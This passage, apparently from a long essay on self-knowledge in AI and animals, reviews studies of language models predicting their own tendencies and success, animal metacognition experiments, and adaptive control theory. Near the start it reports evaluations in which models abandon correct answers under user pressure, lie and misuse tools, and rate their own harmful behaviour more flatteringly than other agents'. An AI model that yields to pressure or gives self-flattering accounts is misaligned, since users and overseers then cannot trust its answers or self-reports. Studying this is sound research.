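The tests so far mostly concern one response at a time. A self-model in the ordinary sense would also cover tendencies, such as how often a model gives in to pressure. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured such tendencies across nine evaluations of behaviour, including bias, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. In one evaluation, they recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, separately for each academic subject. They then calculated the correlation between these rates and the model's predictions, where 1 would mean that the predictions tracked the rates perfectly and 0 that they didn't track them at all.

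| What the predictor saw | Model predicting itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16, the same model predicting AI agents in general |
| The model's record in other conditions | 0.19 | 0.28, Claude Sonnet 4 reading the same record |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28, the same model predicting AI agents in general |

The middle row most closely matches the observer with Agent B's log, and here the observer did better than the model. Overall, the models' answers fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as their own (0.25 against 0.27). Larger models were no better at identifying which tendencies were theirs. Asking a model about itself did consistently make the answer more flattering. On a scale from 0 to 1, models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour 0.15 lower than those of AI agents in general.

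A result like this means little if all models behave alike, because there is then nothing specific to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of a model's behaviour that is specific to it as

1 − (*r* / *c*)²

where *r* is the correlation between its rates and the average of other models' rates, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If *r* is 0.72 and *c* is 0.9, for example, the share is 0.36. The estimates ranged from about 0.04 for general knowledge to about 0.97 for following policies while using tools. The lack of an advantage is therefore most informative for the tool-using tasks. But these involve long interactions, and the models saw only how each one began, so they may have failed because the interactions were hard to foresee.

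Blandfort and Pawar suggest why models might predict their own individual answers but not their own tendencies. A network computes its answer to a prompt whenever it processes that prompt, so training can teach it to report some property of the answer. But no single computation contains the rate at which the network gives in to pressure across hundreds of conversations, so it could report that rate only if it had stored it.

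They tried to supply such facts by training four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict the behaviour in those records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. A system that looked up its own record each time would avoid this problem. But like Agent B, it would have an accurate self-model and no advantage over anyone else who could read the record.

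### Predicting success

Predicting one's behaviour is different from predicting one's success. A model might correctly foresee that it will name Sydney as the capital of Australia without knowing that this is wrong. By simulating itself, a model can find out which answer it will give, but whether that answer is correct depends on the world. Simulation might still help it estimate its chance of being right. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model could look at how its probability is spread over possible answers, and state 80% confidence if one answer has a probability of 80%.

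According to Binder and colleagues, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) had models predict, before answering a factual question, whether they would answer it correctly. The study also compared models' predictions about themselves with predictions by models trained on another model's results. Models of about GPT-3's ability generally predicted themselves better, though the results were mixed.

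Blandfort and Pawar's more recent general-knowledge test gave a less favourable result. When models were shown the exact questions, their predictions of their own success in different subjects had a correlation of 0.43 with their actual results. Their predictions for capable AI agents in general had a correlation of 0.40 with those same results. The average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated more strongly with a model's results, at 0.62, and the average of other models' actual scores did so at 0.83. Models largely do badly in the same subjects, so a model's prediction that it will do badly in one may reflect only that the subject is difficult. Hathidara's household agent raised the same problem, since its confidence mainly separated hard tasks from easy ones.

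These figures compare whole subjects, so they don't show whether a model has privileged information about an individual question, such as that it finds two answers almost equally likely. The overestimates that Barkan and colleagues and Kaddour and colleagues found don't rule this out, because a biased forecast can still contain information that an observer lacks. A model that always overstates its chances by 30 points might still rank its tasks perfectly from most to least likely to succeed. Researchers could test for privileged information by training a second model on the first one's successes and failures on individual questions, then comparing how well each model forecasts the first one's results on new questions. If the second model did just as well, an operator deciding when an agent should ask for help could rely on the agent's record instead of its confidence.

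## Does the adaptation work where there has been no feedback?

An agent's record does little to predict how well it will do at a kind of task it has never tried. Suppose Agents A, B and C each receive their first task labelled "spreadsheet". Agent A has no stored value for that label, and Agent B has no success rate for it. Both can follow a default, such as attempting every new kind of task until they have some results, but the default is the same whether they are good or bad at spreadsheets.

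Agent C can do better because its model covers the parts of the job. It estimates that it writes a correct formula with probability 0.7 and that its import tool works with probability 0.9. If the two are independent, its chance of success is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, just above the threshold of 0.6. It therefore attempts the task, expecting an average of 2.6 points, compared with 2 for asking for help. If the tool really works only 85% of the time, the chance of success is 0.595 and the agent should have asked.

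The test of counterfactual use changes the terms of a familiar task, while the test of transfer uses an unfamiliar task. The investigator has to make sure that no past reward could have taught the system what to do in it. Psychologists who study metacognition in animals, the monitoring and control of their own cognitive processes, have been trying to rule out such learning since 1995. They can't ask an animal how sure it is, so they let it skip questions it might get wrong.

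### A dolphin that declined hard tones

The first of these experiments, described in *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty* (Smith, Jackson and Church, 2019), tested a bottlenosed dolphin called Natua. On half the trials Natua heard a tone of 2,100 Hz and had to touch one paddle. On the other half he heard a lower tone, from 1,200 to 2,099 Hz, and had to touch another. Once he had learned this, the researchers added a third paddle that let him decline the trial. Declining earned no food but made the next tone easy.

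Natua used the third paddle most at about 2,085 Hz, roughly an eighth of a semitone below the high tone. This was also about where he stopped being able to tell the tones apart. According to *Animal Metacognition* (Smith, Beran and colleagues, 2009), he swam at the paddles so fast on easy trials that his bow wave sometimes soaked the electronics, but he slowed down and wavered on hard ones.

Natua could have learned to decline the tones just below 2,100 Hz from feedback alone, without knowing when he was unsure. Those tones had earned him little food and many timeouts, the pauses that followed errors. An agent that stored a learned value for each band of pitch, as Agent A does for each task label, would come to decline the same tones without any information about its own hearing.

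Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), proposes moving the dolphin's whole task to higher pitches, so that the high tone is 3,100 Hz and the low ones run from 2,200 to 3,099 Hz. A dolphin that recognised its own difficulty should start declining tones just below 3,100 Hz straight away, whereas one that had learned to avoid particular pitches would have to learn again from new errors.

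### Public and private information

Hampton's proposal depends on a distinction between public and private information. Suppose a colleague asks a psychologist whether they remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book. The psychologist has to search their memory, and nobody else can see the result, so the judgment uses privileged access. If a friend asks whether the psychologist could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, the psychologist can confidently say yes, but only because they know they are an expert and that six-year-olds ask simple questions. The friend knows this too and could have made the same forecast, so this judgment uses public information.

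Hampton lists four explanations for how an animal succeeds at declining hard tests. Only the last, introspection, relies on private information about the animal's own cognitive state.

| Explanation | How it would apply to Natua | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental cues | Certain tones have earned little food | Change the stimuli or the task and see whether declining carries over at once |
| The animal's own behaviour as a cue | He has learned that wavering usually ends in a timeout | Offer the choice before the test appears |
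| Response competition | Neither of the first two paddles attracts him strongly, so he drifts to the third | Offer the choice before or after the test, never during it |
| Introspection | He detects his own uncertainty | None; it gains support as the others fail |

Response competition is easy to confuse with the use of behaviour as a cue, but it requires no learning about hesitation. In one task, an experimenter hides food in one of several opaque tubes, sometimes in full view of the animal and sometimes behind a screen. The animal can bend down and look through the tubes before choosing. Chimpanzees, orangutans and rhesus monkeys look more often when they haven't seen where the food went. They may look because they know that they don't know where it is. Response competition could also explain the difference, because an animal that has seen the food may reach for it so quickly that it has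 no time to look.

If the urge to reach suppresses looking, a better reward should reduce looking further. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reports that apes and macaques didn't behave this way. In one study, apes that had already seen the food being hidden looked more often when the food was better. This counts against response competition, though the paper suggests that apes may just enjoy looking at good food.

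The experiment with Natua ruled out none of the three public explanations. The tones always came from the same range, the third paddle was available at the same time as the other two, and he had time to notice himself wavering.

### A memory test with nothing to remember

Hampton's own experiment on rhesus monkeys, published in 2001, dealt with the three explanations more thoroughly. Each day a monkey worked with four new clip-art pictures. On each trial it saw one of them and then waited. The test was to pick out the picture it had seen, and a correct choice won a peanut. On two thirds of trials, before the test appeared, the monkey could choose to take it or to decline and get an ordinary food pellet for certain. On the remaining trials it had to take the test.

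The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take, so they must have been declining the ones they were more likely to fail. They declined before seeing the test, so they couldn't have been responding to their own hesitation over the answer, and there were no answers to choose from instead of declining. The pictures changed daily, which made it hard to learn which ones to avoid.

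Hampton then varied the delay from 12.5 to 200 seconds, and the monkeys declined the test more often after longer waits. On some trials he showed no picture, and the monkeys declined the great majority of those tests. Smith, Jackson and Church point out that the monkeys declined these blank trials far more often than ordinary trials with the same delay, so they can't have been relying only on the length of the wait.

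An observer would also have noticed that there was no picture, so the blank trials are better evidence of transfer than of private information. The difference in accuracy between chosen and compulsory tests is stronger evidence of private information, because the monkey might remember the picture on one trial and forget it on another with the same picture and delay.

Hampton admits that a monkey might instead have noticed whether it was alert or distracted, perhaps from its posture, and learned to take tests only when alert. This would explain the blank trials only if seeing a picture made the monkey alert. Hampton considers introspection the most likely explanation of this experiment, but only tentatively, because the list of alternatives may be incomplete.

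### Bets that carried over to new tasks

A monkey can also report its confidence by betting. In experiments by Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace, a monkey answered a question and then, before learning whether it was right, chose a high or a low bet. A high bet won three tokens for a correct answer and lost three for a wrong one. A low bet won one token either way. The monkey could later exchange tokens for food. If *p* is its chance of being right, a high bet is worth on average

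3*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 3

tokens, which is more than 1 when *p* is greater than two thirds. The choice has the same form as the one Agents A, B and C face, except that the monkey makes it after the attempt.

Kornell, Son and Terrace (2006), in *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys*, taught monkeys to bet on their answers in perceptual tasks. The monkeys immediately transferred the skill to a new perceptual task and to a memory task, in which they had to pick the picture they had seen earlier out of a set of nine. They bet high more often when they were right. In a second experiment, monkeys learned to request hints on problems they would otherwise have had to solve by trial and error.

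Immediate transfer between such different tasks rules out the idea that the monkeys had learned to bet low on particular pictures, but they could still have relied on a cue that all the tasks share. Hampton notes that the monkeys took longer over answers that turned out to be wrong, and that they bet low after slow answers. A monkey that had learned this rule on the first task would also do well on the second, because slow answers are usually less accurate in both. An observer could use the same rule by timing the monkey's answers.

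Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, checked this possibility in a different task. Six monkeys saw five pictures in a row and then had to pick which of two had come first or decline the test. The test was easier when the two pictures were further apart in the sequence, and the monkeys declined fewer of the easier tests. They took 1,565 milliseconds on average to decline a test and 1,367 to accept one. But their response times showed no clear relation to the distance between the pictures, so Templer and colleagues conclude that slowness wasn't their cue for declining. With only six monkeys, though, the experiment could have missed a weak relation.

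Brown (2015), in *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*, tried to leave fewer cues shared between tasks. Brown first taught monkeys to decline difficult judgments of size, then moved them to judgments of brightness, arc length and rotation, then to a memory test, and finally to a memory test where they had to choose whether to decline before seeing the options. The visible features that marked a hard trial changed at each step, and in the final test the monkeys could not use the options to judge difficulty. Brown regards the results as provisional evidence that monkeys can use a private signal, such as uncertainty, across all these tasks.

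An animal might also prepare a separate strategy for each task if it does many trials of that task in a row. To prevent this, Smith, Redford and colleagues mixed four tasks at random from one trial to the next in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) adaptively monitor uncertainty while multi-tasking*. Four of the five macaques still declined trials adaptively.

### Feedback delayed and out of order

Changing the task removes familiar stimuli, but the animal can still learn from feedback in the new task. A quick learner might need only a few errors, and its performance could then be mistaken for immediate transfer. In *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals in the comparative study of uncertainty*, Smith, Redford and colleagues therefore made the feedback almost useless for learning about individual trials. Two monkeys judged whether boxes of dots were sparse or dense, and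 could decline to judge. They received their results only at the end of a block of trials, with all the rewards first and all the timeouts afterwards, so they could not connect a timeout with the box that caused it.

One of the two monkeys still declined adaptively. Its results are unusually informative because it had put the boundary between sparse and dense in the wrong place. The boxes had 26 levels of density, and levels 1 to 13 were sparse, but this monkey switched from answering "sparse" to answering "dense" at around level 9. It was therefore right on 95% of the trials it attempted at level 6, but only 24% at level 13. Smith, Beran and colleagues report that it declined trials at these two levels equally often.

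An agent that learned from reward would have declined level 13 far more often than level 6. The monkey instead declined most near its own boundary, where it found the decision hard, and less often the further a box was from that boundary in either direction. This is strong evidence that the monkey wasn't just avoiding boxes that had earned it little, but much weaker evidence that it represented its own chance of success. If it did, it was badly wrong about level 13, where it would have gained by declining nearly every time.

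Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, combined the two controls. Humans and monkeys did a series of tasks with only delayed, rearranged feedback. A monkey that had learned to judge the density of dots might next have to judge the length of lines or the flatness of ellipses. Both species still declined the hardest trials. Of all the animal experiments, this comes closest to the test of transfer defined here, because the monkeys had neither the old stimuli nor usable feedback on the new ones.

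Research on people suggests that a sense of confidence might help them learn when feedback is missing. Hainguerlot, Vergnaud and de Gardelle (2018), in *Metacognitive ability predicts learning cue-stimulus associations in the absence of external feedback*, measured how closely 65 people's confidence matched their accuracy on a perceptual task. In a separate session, the participants had to learn which cues predicted the right answer without being told whether their answers were correct. Those whose confidence had matched their accuracy more closely learned more. They may have used confidence in place of feedback, although a comparison between people can't rule out some other ability that improves both confidence judgments and learning.

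### A constant pull towards declining

Some sceptics think that even a clear preference for declining hard tests doesn't require monitoring. Jonathon Crystal and Allison Foote reported evidence of metacognition in rats in 2007. The rats heard a noise lasting between 2 and 8 seconds and had to classify it as short or long. They earned six pellets for a correct answer, none for a wrong one and three for declining. The rats declined more often when the noise was near the middle of the range, and on hard trials they were more accurate when they had been free to decline. Two years later, in *Metacognition in animals*, Crystal and Foote concluded that a much simpler process could explain these results.

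The process comes from a mathematical model that J. David Smith, who led the dolphin study, published with colleagues in 2008. Each noise creates a pull towards "short" or "long" that is strong for extreme durations and weak near the middle. Declining has a small, constant pull because it always earns something. The animal chooses the response with the strongest pull.

An invented example shows how this improves accuracy. A rat hears the same fairly short noise 100 times. On 60 trials the noise sounds clearly short, and the rat would answer 54 of them correctly. On the other 40 it sounds in between, and the rat would get 20 right by guessing. If the rat has to answer every time, it scores 74%. If it can decline, the constant pull toward declining is the strongest one on the 40 unclear trials, so the rat declines those and scores 90% on the rest. The rat only follows the strongest pull on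 each trial, even though it seems to know which trials it would fail.

In the model, the decline response has a constant pull because it is rewarded. In the experiment with delayed feedback, declining earned the monkeys nothing except the next trial, so the pull would need another explanation. However, the model would predict the symmetry around level 9, because the pull towards either answer is weakest at the animal's own boundary. The delayed-feedback results are therefore stronger evidence against the idea that animals avoid badly rewarded stimuli than against this model.

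Crystal and Foote extend the model to Hampton's monkeys by replacing the clarity of a noise with the strength of a fading memory. This is harder to picture because the monkeys chose whether to take the test before it appeared, when there were no answers to respond to. The strength of the memory would have to act on that choice instead. A monkey would then take tests when its memory was strong and decline them when it was weak, which is close to what Hampton means by monitoring memory. The dispute is then whether the strength of a memory can control the choice without the monkey representing that strength.

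Smith, Jackson and Church dismiss such models as psychologically empty, because the same equations would fit a person who was consciously weighing their doubts. That is a fair objection to anyone who treats a good fit as proof that nothing more is happening. It also means that the pattern the equations fit can't prove metacognition.

Smith, Beran and colleagues describe six capuchin monkeys that learned to classify boxes of dots as sparse, medium or dense. They easily learned the "medium" response when it earned food. In another version of the task, the only categories were sparse and dense, which made the same intermediate boxes hard to classify. The monkeys could decline these boxes but hardly ever did. Even when the researchers lengthened the timeout for an error to 90 seconds, so that a monkey could miss up to 30 further trials, five of the six barely used the option. If declining were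 only a rewarded habit, the capuchins should have learned it as they did the "medium" response. But Subias and colleagues note that capuchins tolerate risk well, so they may have been unsure and answered anyway.

### Being uncertain and knowing it

The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts that animals respond sensibly to difficulty but disputes what they represent. He calls an explanation first-order if it refers only to an animal's representations of the world, and metacognitive if it requires representations of the animal's own beliefs. Subias and colleagues set out the first-order account, in which an animal may decline a test because it judges the test risky, without representing its own uncertainty. It may look into a tube because not knowing where the food is makes it curious. A hard choice may also make it anxious, and it may do what relieves the anxiety.

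The psychologist Josef Perner raises a related problem, that being in a state is different from knowing one is in it. A person can be tired without noticing, and a monkey that can't decide between two pictures may likewise be uncertain without representing its uncertainty. The uncertainty could still make the monkey slower, more anxious and more likely to decline. Transfer to new tasks can't show whether the monkey represents its uncertainty, because an unnoticed state could have the same effects in every task.

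One reply is that confidence can vary independently of memory. Damage or disruption to parts of the frontal cortex can impair monkeys' bets while leaving their memory intact. Healthy monkeys can also have the wrong level of confidence. In an experiment described by the University of Rochester, monkeys placed high bets more often when the pictures had strong contrast, even though contrast didn't affect how accurately they remembered the pictures. If the state of the memory controlled the bet directly, changing the contrast should not have changed the bets. Something else must be producing the monkey's confidence, and it can be mistaken, as a representation can.

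But contrast is a public cue. A monkey that bets high because a picture looks clear may be judging the picture rather than its own memory, as Carruthers would expect. People make the same mistake, so Subias and colleagues think it may be wrong to rule out metacognition whenever an animal relies on an external cue. An animal's own movements raise the same difficulty. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* points out that anyone can see a chimpanzee's hand waver, but only the chimpanzee can feel it.

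Many researchers now separate two kinds of metacognition. Declarative metacognition requires concepts of one's own mental states, such as belief. Procedural metacognition, which Proust (2019) defends against Carruthers, requires only that an animal monitor and control its own thinking, for example by looking for more information when something is hard to recall. Hampton describes a simple form this monitoring could take, in which a monkey has an indicator that a memory is present and uses it to accept or decline tests without access to what the memory contains.

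Ramsey requires that a representation serve some function as a representation. An indicator of this kind could meet that requirement and count as a very small self-model, especially if it had several uses, as Agent B's success rate could. One example would be a signal that guided both a monkey's bets and its requests for hints. But Kornell and colleagues studied betting and hint requests in separate experiments, so a different cue may have guided each.

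Subias and colleagues report a consensus, as of 2024, that great apes and some macaques monitor and control some of their cognitive processes, and that simple learning by association can't fully explain how primates behave in these tests. The evidence is strongest for rhesus macaques, which have succeeded under many controls at tasks that let them decline a trial, bet on their answer or seek information. Most of the evidence for apes comes from the tubes task, where response competition is still a possible explanation. Chimpanzees have also passed a test that avoids this problem. After matching pictures on a computer, they had to walk to a food dispenser before learning whether they were right, and they set off more often when they had answered correctly. The results for capuchins are mixed, and the one study of lemurs found no sign of metacognition. Researchers have not agreed on whether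 any of these animals know that they are uncertain.

### When confidence meets an unfamiliar task

Experimenters can control a language model's feedback far better than a monkey's. They can train the model to estimate its own chance of success in one domain, stop training, and then test it in another without telling it any results. If the model does well there, it can't have learned to do so from rewards for its answers on the test.

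Kadavath and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2022, when they trained models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question. The skill partly carried over to new kinds of task, but the models' probability estimates were less reliable there. An agent with this weakness could rank new tasks correctly and still lose points. Suppose it succeeds at one new kind of task 50% of the time and at another 80% of the time, but estimates 70% and 90%. With a threshold of 60%, it attempts both. It earns nothing on average on the first, where asking would have earned 2 points.

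In the same study, a model's estimate rose when the prompt included a text relevant to the question or a hint for solving a maths problem. So the models were responding to the information available for each question, not only to its subject. Similarly, an ape stops looking into tubes once it has seen where the food went. But as with the ape, an observer who could see the prompt might also have raised their own estimate.

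Binder and colleagues' models could also predict their own short answers to new kinds of prompt. But a model that simulates its next few words can make such predictions in any domain without a stored description of its abilities.

Confidence can also transfer because of something about the tasks rather than the agent. Suppose Agent A stored its learned values by number of files instead of by label, and has averaged a gain of 6 points on one-file tasks and a loss of 4 on ten-file tasks. When its first "spreadsheet" task arrives with ten files, it asks for help at once. It is probably right to ask, even though it has had no feedback on spreadsheets, but it has only learned that large tasks go badly. A language model could use long questions, rare words and requests for exact figures in the same way. Hathidara's agent could use the difference between hard and easy household tasks, which accounted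 for much of what it had learned.

To exclude a general cue to difficulty, an experimenter has to change the agent's ability while keeping the task the same. Hampton did something similar by varying whether a monkey had a memory to use. With a language model, the experimenter could make two copies, teach one facts that the other never sees, and ask both the same new questions that depend on those facts. Neither copy should receive feedback on its answers or confidence. The questions look equally hard to both, so a difficulty cue learned before the copies separated would give both the same confidence. If the copy that learned the facts is more confident, but only on questions they help it answer, its confidence depends on something about itself.

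## Can the self-model be separated from the controller?

Teaching a language model new facts changes both what it can answer and how confident it is. A system passes the separability test only if an experimenter can change either one without changing the other. A car's speedometer passes because disconnecting it doesn't change the car's speed, and it still shows the right speed if the engine loses power.

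A speedometer is also a distinct part that a mechanic can find and remove. But whether two things are separate parts doesn't always match whether one can be changed without affecting the other. A skill may fail without the self-model even if the self-model has its own component. And when the two share every part of a network, an experimenter with precise enough tools may still be able to change only one of them.

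### Two ways to tune a heater

Control engineers distinguish indirect from direct adaptive control. An indirect controller estimates the properties of the system it controls and works out its action from that estimate. A direct controller uses the error to adjust its own settings without making such an estimate. It seems that only an indirect controller should have a separable model.

A plant with one unknown parameter shows why this is too simple. Suppose it is 0 °C outside and a room keeps an unknown fraction *a* of its warmth each hour. If the room is at *x* degrees and the heater adds *u* degrees, the temperature an hour later is

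*x*′ = *ax* + *u*

To reach a target *r*, a controller that knew *a* would set *u* = *r* − *ax*. The direct controller instead sets *u* = *r* − *kx*, where *k* is an adjustable setting. It then corrects *k* using the control error, which is how far the room ended up from the target:

*k* ← *k* + *γ*(*x*′ − *r*)*x*

Here *γ* is a small step size. The indirect controller keeps an estimate *â* of the fraction *a* and sets *u* = *r* − *âx*. It predicts that the room will reach *âx* + *u*, and corrects *â* using the prediction error:

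*â* ← *â* + *γ*(*x*′ − (*âx* + *u*))*x*

Suppose *a* is really 0.8, both controllers start at 0.6, and the target and the room are both at 20 °C. Both controllers add 20 − 0.6 × 20 = 8 degrees, and the room reaches 24 °C. The direct controller's error is 4 degrees because the room is that far above the target. The indirect controller's error is also 4 degrees because it predicted 20 °C. With a step size of 0.00125, both controllers' values of *a* rise to 0.7. The two controllers always match because the indirect controller always chooses the action it predicts will reach the target, so its prediction error always equals its control error.

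*The Rationale for Second Level Adaptation* (2015) compares the two methods for plants with several unknown parameters and describes their update rules as very similar, except that one uses the control error and the other the identification error. The control theorists Kumpati Narendra and Lena Valavani showed in 1979 that direct and indirect schemes are equivalent under certain conditions. Narendra and Lin likewise say the equivalence holds only in some cases.

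A worn relay shows why the conditions matter. Suppose a room needs 10 degrees of heat, but the heater's relay drops one command in five, so only a fraction *b* = 0.8 of the heat arrives. An estimate of *b* would be a small self-model, because the relay is part of the heating system. The direct controller multiplies the required heat by a setting *k*, while the indirect controller divides it by an estimate of *b*. Both *k* and the estimate start at 1, so each controller first commands 10 degrees and 8 arrive. With a step size of 0.01, the direct controller then raises *k* to 1.2 and commands 12 degrees, while the indirect controller lowers its estimate to 0.8 and commands 12.5.

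The controllers now behave differently, but an engineer could remove the difference by giving the direct controller an update rule that keeps *k* equal to 1 divided by the other controller's estimate. *Adaptive Control* (2024) presents a general version of this method. If engineers describe the plant using the controller's settings, estimating the plant and tuning the controller become the same calculation, which removes the design block that converts plant estimates into controller settings. *Discrete-Time Adaptive State Tracking Control Schemes Using Gradient Algorithms* (2023) uses a related description for plants with several state variables and derives the indirect update by much the same procedure as the direct one.

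Even specialists have disagreed about which schemes are direct and which are indirect. *Adaptive Control* notes that engineers have presented several well-known methods as indirect although they estimate the controller's settings directly. *Adaptive Control Theory* finds a similar ambiguity in a relay controller, which switches its output fully one way or the other. The relay seems to select a lower gain whenever the error grows if one compares it with controllers whose output is proportional to the error, but it selects nothing if one counts the relay itself as a basic control policy.

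A change of goal can reveal a difference between the two controllers that isn't apparent from their equations. Suppose the owner wants the room to move only halfway to the target each hour. The right action is then (*x* + *r*)/2 − *ax*, and the indirect controller can put its estimate of *a* into this formula at once. The direct controller has to retune *k*, unless someone also uses *k* as an estimate of *a* in the formula.

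Some controllers keep both an estimate of the plant and a set of controller settings, and link the two. *Combined Direct and Indirect Approach to Adaptive Control* describes a scheme that calculates errors from the plant estimates and the current controller settings together, then uses these errors to update both. An engineer can identify the estimates and the settings as separate quantities, but their effects are not separate, because overwriting an estimate would also change the settings through the updates.

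### Finding a model in ordinary feedback

In internal model control, the controller runs a model of the plant alongside the plant itself, subtracts the model's prediction from the measured output, and responds to the difference. If the model is perfect and nothing disturbs the plant, the difference is zero and the controller acts without any correction from feedback.

Suppose a heater warms a room by 2 degrees for each unit of power *u*. Ignoring delays, an ordinary feedback controller might set the power to twice the difference between the target *r* and the temperature *y*:

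*u* = 2(*r* − *y*)

A controller with an internal model might use this rule instead:

*u* = 0.4(*r* − (*y* − 2*u*))

The term 2*u* is the predicted effect of the heater, so *y* − 2*u* estimates the part of the temperature that doesn't come from the heater. Moving the *u* terms to one side gives 0.2*u* = 0.4(*r* − *y*), which is the ordinary rule again, even though the controller looks more sophisticated.

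The Youla parametrisation, named after the engineer Dante Youla, makes the same point about a very large class of controllers. If a plant is linear and stable by itself, engineers can write every linear controller that keeps the whole loop stable in the form

*C* = *Q* / (1 − *PQ*)

where *C* is the ordinary controller, *P* is an accurate model of the plant and *Q* is a stable filter. In the heater example, *P* is 2 and *Q* is 0.4, which gives *C* = 2. Unstable plants need a more complicated formula.

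Like the good regulator theorem, this result lets us describe controllers as containing a model even if nobody designed them to have one. But the algebra also works with a wrong model. If we replace the heater's effect of 2 degrees with 3, the rule *u* = (2/7)(*r* − (*y* − 3*u*)) also reduces to *u* = 2(*r* − *y*). The ordinary controller is consistent with both models, so we have no reason to say that it contains either. Engineers need an accurate *P* to guarantee stability, but they use it in their analysis, so this doesn't show that the controller contains it.

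To find out whether a device contains a model, an engineer has to change the device. If the device computes the second rule, some component stores the 2. Changing that number to 1 while leaving the 0.4 alone reduces the response from twice the error to two thirds of it. A device that only doubles the error has no component that the engineer could change in this way.

### When estimating and acting depend on each other

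Sometimes engineers can design the estimator and the controller separately and still get the best possible result. The separation principle states the best-known conditions for this. The plant must be linear and its rules known, the noise must follow a bell curve, and the penalty being minimized must depend on the squares of the errors and the control effort. The best system then uses a Kalman filter to estimate the plant's state, followed by a control rule that treats the estimate as exact. Engineers can design the filter without knowing the goal, and the control rule without knowing how noisy the sensors are.

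The principle can fail when the plant's rules are uncertain. Around 1960, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum pointed out that an action then both moves the plant towards or away from the goal and reveals information about how the plant works. He called the problem of balancing these effects dual control.

An agent that is uncertain about its own ability faces the same problem. Suppose it expects two "spreadsheet" tasks and thinks its success rate on them is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.2. As before, success earns 10 points, failure loses 10 and asking for help earns 2. The two rates average 0.55, so an attempt earns 1 point on average. An agent that treated 0.55 as its exact success rate would ask for help both times and earn 4 points.

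It can do better by attempting the first task. If it succeeds, the higher rate becomes much more likely, its expected success rate rises to about 0.77, and a second attempt is worth about 5.5 points. If it fails, it can ask for help with the second task and earn 2. The whole plan is worth on average

1 + 0.55 × 5.45 + 0.45 × 2 = 4.9

points. The attempt is worthwhile only because of what the agent may learn from it. If the agent knew that its rate was exactly 0.55, or expected only one spreadsheet task, it should ask for help.

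The best decision rule therefore depends on how the agent's estimate will change after each possible result, so nobody can design the estimator and the decision rule independently. But an experimenter might still be able to separate them, because the agent might store its two probabilities in one place and its decision rule in another. The experimenter could then overwrite the probabilities and see the agent's choices change while its skill with spreadsheets stayed the same.

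Exploration alone is not evidence of a self-model, since Agent A could explore by attempting unfamiliar tasks at random. It would be better evidence if an agent explored more when it was less certain of its ability and when more tasks of the same kind remained.

### Impairing confidence without impairing the skill

Research on monkeys provides some of the strongest evidence for separable effects. Miyamoto, Osada and colleagues (2017), in *Causal neural network of metamemory for retrospection in primates*, showed macaques four pictures in a row, followed by a test picture. The monkeys indicated whether the test picture was one of the four, then made a high or low bet on their answer. Brain scans showed that two areas at the front of the brain were more active when the monkeys went on to bet high, part of area 9 for the first three pictures in the list and part of area 6 for the last one.

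The researchers then injected each area with muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences nerve cells. Silencing area 9 made the monkeys' bets less accurate on the first three pictures but not on the last, while silencing area 6 made them less accurate only on the last. Neither injection impaired the monkeys' ability to recognise the pictures, and saline injections had no effect on their bets.

Each injection affected confidence in a particular kind of memory. This crossed pattern is more informative than a general decline in betting, which could have meant that the monkeys were drowsy or had forgotten how the bets worked. In a later experiment, which Miyamoto reports in *Reversible Silencing of the Frontopolar Cortex Selectively Impairs Metacognitive Judgment on Non-experience*, silencing area 10 similarly impaired the monkeys' confidence judgments about pictures they had not seen before,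 but not their ability to identify them as new.

In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, Cai, Jin and colleagues (2022) tested perception and used a different measure of confidence: how long a monkey was willing to wait for a possible reward. Two monkeys judged the resolution of images, then had to keep a hand on the screen for an unpredictable time to have a chance of a reward. A monkey that thought it was wrong could give up early.

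Normally the monkeys waited longer after correct answers. A magnetic pulse to area 46d, delivered 100 milliseconds after the images appeared, removed this difference. The pulse didn't change how often the monkeys were right or how long they waited on average. Their overall confidence was about the same, but it no longer depended on whether they were right. A pulse 100 milliseconds after the answer had no such effect, which suggests that this area contributes to confidence while the monkey is making its decision.

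After the early pulse, but not after a sham pulse, the monkeys also tended to wait longer when they had answered quickly. Cai and colleagues suggest that the monkeys began to use speed in place of their usual signal. The correlation was weak (−0.195), but if they are right, a system can lose its private measure of confidence and fall back on a cue that any observer could use.

A study of permanent brain damage is harder to interpret. *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* (Kwok, Cai and Buckley, 2019) compared seven unoperated monkeys with three that had lesions in the upper dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and three that had lesions in the orbitofrontal cortex. Neither lesion impaired memory for locations, but the dorsolateral lesion lowered metacognition scores on a spatially demanding task. However, the monkeys could not bet or decline,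 so the researchers counted fast answers as confident ones. The lesion may therefore have changed the relation between speed and accuracy without changing how confident the monkeys were.

According to the review *The neural basis of metacognitive ability*, damage to the human prefrontal cortex can make people's reports about their own performance less accurate while leaving the performance relatively intact. The review also cites some evidence that judgments about performance made before and after a task depend on different brain regions.

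These experiments cover only half of the test, because they change confidence without impairing the skill. For the other half, Subias and colleagues describe an experiment in which magnetic stimulation disrupted a monkey's memory. The monkey still declined memory tests appropriately, so its monitoring seems to have kept working while its memory was impaired. But this evidence comes from only one monkey.

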